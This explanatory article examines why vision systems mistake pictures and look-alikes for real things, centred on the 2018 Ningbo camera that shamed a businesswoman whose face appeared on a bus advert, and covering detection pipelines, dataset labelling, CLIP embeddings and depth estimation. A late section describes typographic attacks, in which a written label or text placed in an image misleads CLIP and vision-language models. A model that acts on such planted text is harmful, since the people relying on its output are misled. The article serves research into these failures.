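# Vision systems that mistake pictures and look-alikes for real people and objects

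## From camera image to automatic action, and the Ningbo bus case

Computer vision software extracts information from images, such as which objects are present, where they are and whose face appears. Police forces, carmakers and security firms now use this software to trigger actions directly, so a camera image can lead to a fine, an emergency stop, an unlocked account or a police call-out, sometimes before anyone has looked at the picture. Some errors occur because something only looks like what the software is searching for. A depiction is a flat or three-dimensional image of a thing, such as a photograph, poster, screen, painting or statue. A look-alike is a real object that resembles a different kind of object, as a large dog may resemble a bear in a dim picture. Systems in everyday use have acted on both as if they were the real thing.

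### The bus in Ningbo

On 21 November 2018, a traffic camera in Ningbo, in eastern China, photographed a bus with an advertisement showing the face of Dong Mingzhu. She chairs Gree Electric Appliances, the country's biggest maker of air conditioners. The camera was part of a face recognition system for catching people who cross on a red light, and Dong's face appeared on the large street screen the city uses to shame offenders. Shen's *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* reports that the screen also displayed a line of text saying she had just crossed on red. Dong was nowhere near the junction, which Mashable's *Chinese facial recognition system catches jaywalker, turns out to be a bus* (2018) places at Jiangxia Bridge East.

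The traffic police admitted the mistake the same day on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Sophos' *Facial recognition traffic camera mistakes bus for famous woman* (2018) printed a machine translation of their statement. In it, the police said that the system had misidentified portraits on a bus, that they had deleted the images immediately, and that technicians had "completely upgraded the system to reduce the false recognition rate". According to Shen, they also deleted the record of the violation. Gree thanked the police for their hard work and called on the public to obey traffic rules.

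Accounts of the upgrade differ. Tang (2018), writing for Caixin the next day, and Shen both report the police as saying that they had already done it. Li's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* describes the upgrade as still to come, and the BBC's *Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad* (2018) describes work in progress to make the system tell adverts from people. The timing matters a little because a repair finished within a day is probably a small one, such as a stricter setting or an area of the picture that the software now ignores, whereas software that can tell adverts from people would take longer to build and test. Engadget found it unclear what the police could have done about this specific problem. Neither the police statement nor the press coverage named a vendor, gave the score that the software attached to the face, or described the fix.

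The caption on the screen gave the surname as "Ju", not Dong, which complicates the usual account that the software recognised a celebrity. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* takes this as a sign that the system had also confused Dong with another person. If so, the system mistook a picture for a person and also misidentified her, and the public, not the software, recognised Dong. Ningbo's screens show part of an offender's name and identity number, as Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018) explains, so those details may have belonged to someone with no connection to the bus.

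### Capture and detection

The coverage of Ningbo doesn't describe the system's design, but reporters had described similar systems in other cities. Most deployed vision systems follow the same steps in order: they capture an image, detect objects in it, classify or match them, track them from frame to frame, apply a rule, and act. An error reaches the street screen only if none of these steps catches it.

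In Shenzhen, where the shaming of jaywalkers began in April 2017, the camera fires whenever somebody enters the crosswalk during a red light. It sends the photograph to both the screen and a police database, according to a traffic police official's interview relayed by Sophos. The system in Jinan takes four photographs and a 15-second video, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2017). In either case, a single camera turns a scene with depth into a flat grid of pixels. A face ten metres away covers the same patch of that grid as a picture of a face that is three times as large and thirty metres away. To catch the Ningbo error, the installation would have needed a second kind of measurement, such as a second camera for stereo vision or a laser rangefinder, which would have detected the flat side of a bus where a head should have been. The timing also made such errors more likely. When pedestrians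 have a red light, the traffic they are waiting for has a green one, so a camera of this type is active exactly when buses drive through its view.

A detector then searches the image for the kinds of object in its training data. For each detection, it returns a *detection box* (a rectangle around the object), a class label and a *confidence score*. The score, usually a number between 0 and 1, does not necessarily equal the chance that the detection is correct. For example, far fewer than 90% of the boxes that a detector scores at 0.9 may be correct.

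A face detector that drew a box around Dong's portrait was correct in a narrow sense, since the picture did contain a face. But annotators for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, put the failure at this step in the entry *Picture of Woman on Side of Bus Shamed for Jaywalking*, because the detector did not reject a face that was "not a living human". That is a lot to expect of one component. A simpler approach would be to use the other boxes in the picture. Detectors find buses easily, and a rule that discards any face wholly inside a vehicle's box would have removed Dong, along with the passengers at the windows. It would also have removed a real offender walking in front of the bus, whose face falls inside the same box, unless the software also looked for a body with its feet on the road. A reader of the Sophos article joked that Dong must have appeared to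 be 2.4 metres tall, which suggests another check. Because the camera is fixed, software can work out roughly how high and how large the face of a person standing on the crosswalk should be.

### Classification and face matching

Once the software has a box, it has to decide what or who is inside. Many systems do this with a *closed-set classifier*, a model that must choose among the classes in its training data. The network first computes a raw score *z* for each class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class *i* out of *n* classes:

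p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

These numbers look like probabilities, and engineers commonly use the largest one as the confidence score. But softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Adding 7 to every *z* multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier with three classes receives two images, one of a pedestrian and one of a horse, an animal absent from its training data.

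| Input | Raw scores: pedestrian, cyclist, car | Softmax: pedestrian, cyclist, car |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 9.0, 6.0, 5.5 | 0.926, 0.046, 0.028 |
| Horse | 2.0, −1.0, −1.5 | 0.926, 0.046, 0.028 |

The horse produces much weaker evidence for every class, but it resembles a pedestrian somewhat more than it resembles a cyclist or a car. Softmax keeps only the differences in evidence between classes, so the model labels the horse a pedestrian with a score of 0.926, the same as for the real pedestrian. No cut-off on that score can separate the two images. Many detectors add a "background" class, which helps with the kinds of background in the training images but may do little for anything else.

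The horse is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning an input unlike those in the model's training data. Dong's portrait is a less obvious case. A large face moving sideways through a crosswalk is unusual in a street scene, but the cropped image of it is a clear, front-facing photograph of a face, and face recognition models learn from photographs of faces. A test for unusual inputs would have had to examine the whole scene to detect anything unusual.

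A system usually names a person by comparing the new image, the *probe*, with a *gallery* of images of known people and returning a ranked list of the likeliest identities, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes for police use. The list has a top entry even when the person is not in the gallery, so the software can report no match only if its designers have set a minimum similarity. Images with few pixels between the eyes can significantly degrade the performance of even state-of-the-art systems. A small or blurred image of a moving bus, matched without a strict minimum similarity, could explain the surname "Ju", though the police did not confirm this.

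A stricter minimum might have kept the wrong name off the screen, but it would not have fixed the more basic error of treating a picture as a person who was present. If the matching had worked perfectly, the caption would have read "Dong", which would have made the false accusation more believable. To catch a depiction at this step, the system needs a separate liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a person who is present. John Honovich, replying to Miller (2018) in *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker*, a thread on a surveillance-industry forum, thought such checks would be hard to carry out over such a large, deep area.

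### Tracking, decision and action

Tracking links the boxes in successive frames that seem to belong to the same object, which gives each object a path and a speed. A pedestrian walks from the kerb across the lanes, whereas Dong's face moved along a lane at the speed of the bus and kept a fixed position relative to its windows and wheels. A rule that accepted only paths running from one kerb towards the other would have rejected the face, and a 15-second video like the one in Jinan contains enough information to apply such a rule. Speed alone is a weaker test, because Ningbo's cameras also recorded people on non-motor vehicles, and a bus slowing for a junction may go no faster than a bicycle. It is not known whether Ningbo's software tracked anything, and if it judged single photographs, it could not have used motion.

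The decision rule combines these results to determine whether the system acts. For a jaywalking camera, it might require that the pedestrian light is red, that a face lies within the crosswalk region and that the face's confidence score exceeds a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts or raises an alert. The operator chooses the threshold, which affects the balance between two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a report of something that is not there, such as a jaywalker when the camera has seen only a face in a bus advert. A *false negative* is a failure to report something that is there, such as a real jaywalker whose face is in shadow. A higher threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. If the police raised the threshold after the bus case, they may well have missed more jaywalkers without preventing the same error with the next advert, since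 a sharp, well-lit portrait can score higher than a real pedestrian looking at the ground. A better rule would also have required other evidence, such as a body under the face or a path across the road.

The system then acts, and designs differ in how much they do before an officer checks the match. In Jinan the photographs appear on the screen at once. The software compares them with the provincial police database, an officer checks the match, and personal details follow within 20 minutes, according to Shine's *Police go high-tech to shame jaywalkers*. The offender then chooses between a fine of 20 yuan (about $3), a half-hour course on traffic rules and 20 minutes of helping the police with traffic. AFP's *China shames jaywalkers through facial recognition* (2017) describes the same sequence. The officer's check therefore comes before the name and penalty but after the face is public. Had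 Ningbo used this arrangement, the bus advert would still have put Dong's face on the screen for at least some minutes, but an officer would have had a chance to stop the caption.

In Ningbo, a person looking at the whole frame would presumably have noticed that the face was on a bus. A reviewer who sees only the cropped face is less likely to spot such an error, because cropping removes the bus. The workload would not necessarily have prevented a check, since Jinan's system recorded more than 6,000 cases in its first weeks, or roughly 150 to 200 a day. Annotators for the AI Incident Database rated the Ningbo system's autonomy as "medium", their term for a system that decides while a human oversees the resulting action, but none of the press accounts mentions an officer checking the picture before it was displayed. Members of the public spotted the advert and shared pictures of the alert,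 according to The Telegraph's *Chinese businesswoman accused of jaywalking after AI camera spots her face* (2018).

Cities can also make wrong actions less harmful. Jinan began blurring violators' faces and hiding the middle digits of their identity numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Beijing unveils crosswalk with biometric facial recognition to catch jaywalkers*. The argument for human review has continued beyond jaywalking screens. In Rutgers University's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026), experts on automated parking fines call well-trained human reviewers critical to approving tickets.

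### Three different errors

Such cases involve at least three kinds of error with different causes and remedies, though press reports tend to describe them all as cameras being fooled.

In Ningbo the system mistook a portrait of a woman for the woman herself. The label "face" was correct and the portrait showed a real person, but the system failed to detect that she was not there. More training on faces would not obviously help, because the error was not about the face. Information about depth, motion or surroundings might help.

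With a look-alike, the camera films a solid object and the software puts it in the wrong class. *The Camera That Mistook a Woman’s Jumper for a Car* (2021), a blog post from the British regulator, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is named after one such case. The University at Buffalo's *Security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense* (2026) cites recent examples from the Wall Street Journal of doorbell cameras reporting brake lights as house fires and passing dogs as bears. A depth sensor would do little to prevent the dog error, because dogs and bears are both solid. Sharper images, more varied training data or an option to answer "unsure" are more likely to help.

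The remaining error is failing to report a real obstacle because a picture hides it. For example, if a wall across a road is painted to look like more road, the software might mistake it for open space and not report it. This is a false negative, and for a moving vehicle it can be far worse than a needless alert. Lowering the threshold does not reliably help, because the software may not have drawn a box around the wall to score. A setting cautious enough to make a car brake for every cardboard pedestrian may therefore leave it just as likely to hit the painted wall.

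### What incident records can support

Most public knowledge of these errors comes from news stories and databases that collect them. The AI Incident Database entry for Ningbo links 24 reports about one bus, a count that reflects the story's appeal to the press. The entry also gives two dates in different fields, 6 November and 21 November. The later date is better supported, because Tang's article of Thursday 22 November dates the police statement to Wednesday 21 November, and Li dates the camera's error to the same day. The entry lists the Ningbo traffic police as both the developer and the user of the system, which may only reflect that no report named a supplier.

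Engadget's remark that the fix was unclear is an example of a common gap in incident records. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the database, review its collection of more than 750 incidents. They say it relies heavily on press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which often lack the technical facts. They expect some of this uncertainty to persist even if the law made reporting compulsory, because operators may not have kept adequate logs and because it can be impossible to establish that the harm would not have happened without the AI system.

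A more basic limit is that the records can't show how common these errors are, because they list failures that somebody noticed and wrote about, without the number of occasions on which the same system could have failed. The Ningbo police had announced more than 7,800 cases at six intersections by June 2018, but an error rate of about 0.013%, calculated by dividing one bus by 7,800, would mean very little. The bus came five months after that count, the 7,800 are accusations that no outsider is known to have audited, and this error came to light because millions of people knew the face. An unknown model in a shampoo advert, displayed under a stranger's surname, might have passed without comment. The one documented case proves that a working police system could treat an advert as a pedestrian. To estimate how often it did so, someone would have to count the printed faces that passed the cameras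 while the pedestrian light was red, and how many of them the system reported as people.

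## Why a recognition model labels a picture as the thing it shows

The face detector in Ningbo labelled a printed face "face", which was correct by the standards of its training. A recognition model learns from photographs that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that those labels score higher next time. The model receives only pixels, so its "person" category amounts to the pixel patterns found in photographs of people. A good poster of a person produces much the same patterns when a street camera photographs it, because the poster was itself made from a photograph.

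An image of a poster rarely has exactly the same pixels as an image of a person. A poster has edges, glare and a printed texture, and the person on it may be three metres tall or cut off at the waist. If the pixels were identical, no software limited to a single image could tell the two apart. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) argues that an image reduces its subject conceptually as well as from three dimensions to two. A real stop sign is made of a particular material and stands at particular places on the road, and a cropped picture of one keeps little of this information. The paper illustrates the point with René Magritte's *The Treachery of Images*, a 1929 painting of a pipe above the words "This is not a pipe" in French. A detector can use the clues that remain in a picture, but only if training rewards it for doing so.

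A short calculation shows why training often fails to do that. Suppose the training images for a detector include 100 very similar crops, each showing the head and shoulders of someone facing the camera. Ninety-eight show real people and two show posters, which the annotators have correctly labelled as background. Training algorithms commonly penalise a score *p* by −ln *p* when the right answer is "person" and by −ln(1 − *p*) when it isn't. If *q* is the fraction of the crops that show real people, the average penalty is

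L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero at p = q. If the model gives all 100 crops the same score, the best score is 0.98, even for the two posters. Separating the posters perfectly would cut the average penalty from 0.098 to 0. If half the crops had shown posters, separating them would have cut the penalty by 0.693, about seven times as much. When posters are rare in the training images, learning to look for their edges lowers the average penalty only slightly.

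### Benchmarks that count a painting as a correct answer

The instructions for annotating ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of modern image recognition, specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." By contrast, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, tattoos, origami figures, sculptures and toys. Most of the images came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers picked out the results that showed the right object, and graduate students checked the labels. A classifier gets a point for naming the thing shown, so "lighthouse" is the right answer for a cartoon lighthouse, even though no real lighthouse was in front of the camera.

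The researchers tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, and then tried various ways of improving it. The table gives the share of images that each version mislabelled.

| Version | Error on photographs of the 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained on about 10 times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks | 8.9% | 58.5% |
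| Trained on two other kinds of distorted photograph (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

ResNet-50 failed to recognise most of the renditions in the first row, largely because their textures were unfamiliar. This result need not contradict the idea that models take pictures for things. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the renditions as having textures and local image statistics unlike those of ImageNet, and they found that training a model to rely less on natural texture reduced the errors. A photographic poster keeps most of the texture of a photograph, so a classifier like ResNet-50 might have recognised a photographic pedestrian on a bus but missed a cartoon one on a wall.

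The improvements in the lower rows make a model more tolerant of differences in style. Repainting a training photograph of a dog while keeping the label "dog" teaches the model to label a painted dog "dog". Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could also help, which the researchers attribute to the renditions on Instagram. Models trained on images from across the web presumably acquire the same tolerance without anyone planning it, because people caption a drawing of a cat "cat".

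Researchers still use ImageNet-R in this way. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes it among its tests of resistance to attack and measures the "attack success rate" by how much accuracy falls on the renditions, so a model that fails to call an embroidered dog a dog counts as having succumbed to an attack. Labeling a picture as the thing it shows makes sense for image search, where a person who types "lighthouse" may be glad of paintings, and for sorting a photo library or describing pictures to blind users. Automatic braking in a car requires almost the reverse, because a hard stop in traffic for a painted pedestrian risks injury without protecting anyone. The benchmark gives no credit for distinguishing pictures from real things, so a developer who chooses the model with the best ImageNet-R score may be choosing the one most likely to make a car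 brake for a mural.

### How pedestrian datasets label people on posters

Detectors learn from boxes that annotators have drawn around objects, and few general datasets record whether the object in a box is real. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes an exception. Its annotators could add a "Depiction" mark to a box, and they did so for 5.45% of the training boxes, or very roughly 800,000. The mark is separate from the class label, so a detector trained on class labels alone still learns to label a drawing of a dog as a dog.

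City streets are full of posters, so makers of pedestrian datasets have had to decide how to label them. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) relabelled video recorded from a car in Los Angeles. Their annotators could watch the full video to decide whether a person was present. They marked posters and statues as "ignore regions", as they did crowds and areas where they couldn't rule out a person. Most detectors then processed single frames, so they had to match the annotators' labels without the motion that the annotators could see.

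In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) applied the same rule to 5,000 street images, mostly from German cities. They asked annotators to search each image for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark them as ignore regions. The dataset has about 35,000 people and 13,172 ignore regions of all kinds. *WiderPerson* (2019) also has annotators mark fake humans. A survey of street-scene datasets, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), still describes the CityPersons rule.

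The training algorithm skips ignore regions. Elsewhere in the image, it raises the scores of proposed boxes that match a labelled person and lowers the scores of boxes that contain only background. In the earlier calculation, ignoring the two posters would remove them from the average and raise *q* from 0.98 to 1. The best score for any crop of that kind, posters included, would then also be 1. Testing doesn't correct this, because under the CityPersons rules a detection on a poster does not count as a mistake.

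There are good reasons to ignore some regions. When Zhang and colleagues stopped treating them as background, their detector's miss rate on the Los Angeles data fell from 12.70% to 11.37%. This miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find, averaged over a range of thresholds. They describe the regions in that experiment as groups whose members the annotator couldn't tell apart and places where the annotator couldn't tell whether anyone was present. Penalising a detector for finding a person there would often be wrong. But when the region is a poster, the annotator knows that nobody is there, and marking it "ignore" discards that knowledge.

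In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) labelled more than 47,300 images from 31 European cities and gave depictions and reflections their own class. Because they had driving in mind, they counted any detection of a pedestrian on a poster or in a shop window as a false positive. By that standard, clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things their best detector confused with real pedestrians.

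They then varied the threshold from a loose setting, with six false positives per image, to a strict one, with about four per thousand images. As the setting became stricter, depictions and reflections made up a larger share of the false positives, probably because vague shapes get low scores and drop out, whereas a poster can score as high as a person. This is the best evidence from street images that posters make up a larger share of the remaining errors at a stricter threshold. It doesn't show that their absolute number rises, and the total number of false positives fell by a factor of about 1,500.

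Better detectors may have the same effect. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues sorted 402 false positives from an older type of detector and found that the background errors were mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The EuroCity study used a neural network that was better at recognising people, and posters were much more prominent among its errors. Part of the difference may be due to the cities, since people in central Lyon or Barcelona probably walk past more shop windows than people on a Los Angeles boulevard.

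Braun and colleagues suggest training detectors on depictions and reflections as additional classes. They didn't test this, but they did try adding a class for cyclists and other riders, whom a detector can also confuse with pedestrians. When they counted such confusions as errors, the rider class reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.3%. Posters may be harder, because a rider's bicycle or motorbike is inside or just below the detector's bounding box, whereas the evidence that a person is printed often lies outside it. The researchers therefore recommend networks that make more use of the whole scene.

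In another experiment, they added false detections to the training data, labelled as real pedestrians. They used the ones that an early version of a different detector had scored highest, and added 10% as many as there were real pedestrians. The miss rate rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding twice as many wrong boxes at random places had no measurable effect. Labelling mistakes do the most damage when the mislabelled thing looks like a person, as nearly every poster of a person does.

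Wu, Wang and colleagues later introduced a dataset for reflections in *Towards Reflected Object Detection* (2024), labelling real and reflected objects separately. They adapted five current detectors to distinguish the two, found that existing methods had clear limitations, and called for specialised ones.

### The real-versus-lookalike direction in CLIP

Labels determine a model's output, but the model may compute information that its output doesn't use. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, looked for the distinction between real objects and look-alikes inside CLIP, a *vision-language model* that matches images with text. CLIP converts each image or phrase into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which has the same length for both. Training brings the embeddings of images close to those of their captions. To classify an image,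 a user writes several phrases and picks the one whose embedding points in the direction most similar to that of the image's embedding, as measured by cosine similarity.

The RoLA dataset, short for "Real or LookAlike", contains about 500 images of real things and 700 of lookalikes. Its 16 categories are cars, bikes, airplanes, houses and twelve kinds of animal, including dogs, elephants, snakes and scorpions. The lookalikes include both depictions, such as toys, sculptures and drawings, and objects or patterns that resemble an animal or vehicle by accident. The researchers varied the materials, colours and lighting so that a classifier couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that every statue is grey.

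They first tried plain prompts. The best pair, "A photo of a real {object}" and "An image of an object that looks like a {object}", with the category name filled in, sorted 81% of the images correctly. Replacing the second prompt with "A photo of a {object} pareidolia" reduced the accuracy to 59%. *Pareidolia* means seeing a familiar form, such as a face, in an unrelated object. Always answering "lookalike" would have been about as accurate, because lookalikes make up about 58% of the dataset.

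The alternative was to find the difference directly from the images. For each category *k*, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the lookalike images and subtracted the average for the real ones:

d_k = mean(lookalike embeddings in k) − mean(real embeddings in k)

If being a lookalike shifts an image's embedding in a similar way for dogs, cars and spiders, these differences should point in roughly the same direction. To test this, the researchers left out the category under test and averaged the differences for the other K − 1 categories, where K is 16:

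d^(−k) = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ d_i, summed over every category i except k

They then scored each image by its similarity to this average direction and called it a lookalike if the score reached a threshold. Using only this direction, they classified 87.82% of images correctly, with no text prompt and no images of the tested category in the average.

This invented example shows the steps using embeddings with two dimensions, which have no particular meaning. CLIP's embeddings in this study had 512. Suppose real dogs average (0.9, 0.3) and lookalike dogs average (0.7, 0.7), a difference of (−0.2, 0.4). Real cars average (0.5, 0.4) and lookalike cars average (0.5, 0.8), a difference of (0, 0.4). Averaging the two differences gives the direction (−0.1, 0.4), which was calculated without any images of horses. A photograph of a live horse has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), a rocking horse has (0.60, 0.80),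 and the prompt "a photo of a real horse" has (0.80, 0.60). Multiplying an image's coordinates by the prompt's matching coordinates and adding the results gives the image's score.

| Compared with | Live horse | Rocking horse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (0.80, 0.60) | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| Direction (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.016 | 0.260 |
| Prompt shifted towards "real" (0.275, −0.15) | 0.222 | 0.045 |

The prompt matches the rocking horse slightly better than the live one, because both are strongly horse-like. A threshold of 0.15 on the direction score separates them easily, with the rocking horse above it. The last row subtracts three-quarters of the direction score from a quarter of the prompt score, so a high score now means "real".

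In the study, a combination with about these proportions reached roughly 95%, compared with at most 69% for a single real-object prompt without the shift. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the direction contain complementary information. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain much of the information that distinguishes a real object from a lookalike, but an ordinary prompt doesn't extract it well.

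The same shift improved image search. The researchers searched Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web images, and paid workers judged whether the top five results showed real examples. When the query was just the category name, 23.1% did, which suggests that an ordinary search readily mixes real alligators with toy ones. Shifting the query's embedding towards "real" raised this to 77.7%. When the query was "a photo of a real {object}", the shift raised the figure from 66.3% to 83.3%. Searches for lookalikes also improved, though less consistently.

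The researchers could also change captions by shifting an image's embedding before passing it to a caption generator. After a large enough shift towards "lookalike", the caption for a picture of a real cat described a "ceramic cat". This confirms that the direction affects meaning as expected, but also that applying it without knowing whether the picture shows a real object or a lookalike can make a correct caption false.

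These results come from CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of a model from 2021, tested on a small dataset. The team tried several thresholds and step sizes for classification and reported the best, so 88% and 95% are probably somewhat higher than a developer would get by fixing those settings in advance. The paper also gives the best step size for the same pair of prompts as 0.4 in one place and 0.04 in another. More importantly for street cameras, none of the 16 categories is a person, and the listed kinds of lookalike don't include photographs of printed photographs. A plush dog differs from a dog in material and shape, while the portrait on the Ningbo bus differed from a face mainly in its size and surroundings. Even 95% accuracy would be poor for a filter that controls a brake, because the filter would dismiss one real obstacle in twenty if its errors fell evenly on real objects and lookalikes.

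### Written words that stand in for objects

CLIP's training may also explain why it represents a picture and its subject so similarly. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes individual units in CLIP that responded to one subject in several forms. A unit for Spider-Man, for example, responded to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of the comic-book hero and an image of the written word "spider". Such a unit is useful for matching images with captions, since all three images could appear beside a caption containing "spider".

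As a side effect, CLIP could classify an object as whatever a label attached to it said. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a *typographic attack*, and it needs only a pen and paper. The mistake is a more extreme case of the same tolerance, because a written word shares no shape or texture with the thing it names.

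Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, found a transformation of CLIP's embeddings that suppressed much of its response to spelling and made misleading written labels less effective. This result, like the RoLA direction, suggests that CLIP mixes kinds of information that a simple operation can partly separate. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed hundreds of kinds of objects with misleading words attached and found that the words still caused errors in large vision-language models, though a larger language component made the models less vulnerable.

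Text in an image can change what a model reports seeing, even when the text isn't a false label. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers wrote the question into the picture. In one example, a model that had reported no backpack then reported one on somebody walking in the background. Similar changes occurred with a couch, a chair and a laptop. These examples involve instructions, so they don't measure how often a false label makes a model misidentify an object.

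### Vision-language models in 2026

No one appears to have published a version of the RoLA test for the vision-language models of 2026, although related work covers parts of the problem. Unlike a closed-set classifier, these models produce sentences, so they can output "a bus with a woman's portrait on its side". Whether this helps a system depends on how its software uses that output. A rule that searches for the word "woman" would react to the advert just as the older detector did.

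Researchers who check such replies for invented objects face the same difficulty. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) sorts phrases that mention an object without asserting that it is in the scene into categories. One, "depictive", covers phrases such as "a picture of a cat" or "a sign that says no dogs". Others cover uncertain mentions ("possibly a bird") and purposes ("a bench for people to sit on"). Without such categories, a checker that looked for a live cat would mark an accurate description of a cat poster as a mistake. A developer who trained a model on those marks could discourage it from identifying pictures as pictures, which a camera system needs it to do.

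*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) tested how vision models respond to objects that happen to resemble faces. Several models treated faces as human by default, answering "Human" where people saw an animal or a cartoon. The test concerns accidental faces more than printed ones, so it doesn't show how the same models would describe a poster. But one would expect a model rewarded in training for recognising people in any style to answer "Human" to a cartoon-like face. The same tendency can lead a car's detector to draw boxes around the passengers in a bus advert, or a robot to reach for a photograph of a cup.

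## How depth estimates go wrong on flat pictures

Measuring distance reliably would expose many of the pictures that a recognition model labels as real things. The people in a bus advert all lie on one flat panel, and a photograph of a cup has no height above the table. But many cars and robots estimate distance from the same camera images they use to label objects. They do this through *monocular depth estimation*, in which a model predicts the distance of every pixel from a single image. A convincing picture can mislead that model too, and the depth estimate then supports the mistaken label.

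### Why one image cannot fix distance

In a simple model of a camera, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z appears in the image at

x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves x and y unchanged. Each pixel therefore fixes a direction, and the surface it shows could lie anywhere along that direction.

With enough dabs of the right colour, a painter could reproduce a camera's view of a whole road on a flat wall. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and faces a wall 20 metres away. A spot on a real road, 60 metres ahead and 1.5 metres below the camera, would appear 1,000 × 1.5/60 = 25 pixels below the centre of the image. A dab of paint on the wall, half a metre below the camera's height, would appear in the same place, since 1,000 × 0.5/20 is also 25. Testers tried a rough version of this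 by driving a car at a painted wall.

The trade-off between size and distance that lets a large portrait match a nearer face also works for solid objects. In the computer-generated test scenes of *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), one object is 10% to 100% larger than the others and stands farther back, but from a suitable camera position it appears level with them.

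*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that people infer depth from a flat picture using perspective, shading, overlap and relative size. A depth model learns to use similar cues by training on images with known distances. The cues are usually right in training because most of the images show real scenes. If few of them show a wall with a picture of a road on it, the model gains little by learning to recognise such pictures. The same applies to posters in a pedestrian detector's training images.

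*On the Importance of Stereo for Accurate Depth Estimation* (2018) argues that single-image depth estimation is limited by the information in the image rather than by any particular algorithm, since a single photograph easily fools human vision too. Single-image models have improved a great deal since then, but mostly by learning to guess depth more accurately.

The correct depth is sometimes unclear. If a line of sight passes through a window pane to a wall behind it, the distances to both surfaces are valid. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) found that leading depth models differ in which of the two they estimate. A robot about to move its arm needs the distance to the pane, whereas software measuring the room needs the distance to the wall.

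Many depth models also omit scale. They estimate which parts of a scene are nearer and roughly by how much, but not distances in metres. Researchers often *align* such an estimate before scoring it, by finding the scale and shift that best fit the known distances. A moving car has no known distances to align with, so it needs a model that predicts metres directly or another sensor to supply the scale.

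### What a second camera measures

A second camera beside the first sees each object in a slightly different position. This difference, in pixels, is the *disparity*, d. If the cameras are a distance B apart and point the same way, the distance to the object is

Z = fB/d

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and cameras B = 0.12 metres apart, the depth Z in metres is 120/d, where d is the disparity in pixels. Depth is measured along the direction the cameras point, so if the painted wall faces the cameras from 20 metres away, every part of it has a depth of 20 metres and a disparity of 6 pixels. On a real road, disparity would decrease with distance.

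| Part of the road | Disparity if the road is real | Disparity if it is painted on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres ahead | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 60 metres ahead | 2 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 120 metres ahead | 1 pixel | 6 pixels |

These numbers depend on where the paint is, not on what it depicts. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would hit an obstacle 20 metres away in 1.4 seconds, and one 60 metres away in 4.3 seconds.

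To measure disparity, the software has to find the same point in both images, and small matching errors matter more at long range. An error of half a pixel would put the wall somewhere between 18 and 22 metres away, but it would put a real road point at 60 metres anywhere from 48 to 80. The disparities of the wall and the road still differ by 4 pixels, so the software can easily tell them apart. If the wall were 100 metres away and the painted road point appeared to be at 300, the difference would be only 0.8 pixels. *Formulation Of A N-Degree Polynomial For Depth Estimation using a Single Image* (2010) describes how accuracy falls with distance and how matching often fails on areas without texture. A road painted in detail gives the software plenty to match, but a large patch of plain blue sky above it might not.

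### Moving the camera, or timing a laser

A single moving camera can get a second viewpoint by taking another picture a moment later. Nearby things shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, an effect known as *motion parallax*. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car drives 5 metres towards the painted wall in about a third of a second. The wall is then 15 metres away, and the dab of paint has moved from 25 to 33 pixels below the centre. The real road point would be 55 metres away and would have moved only to 27 pixels.

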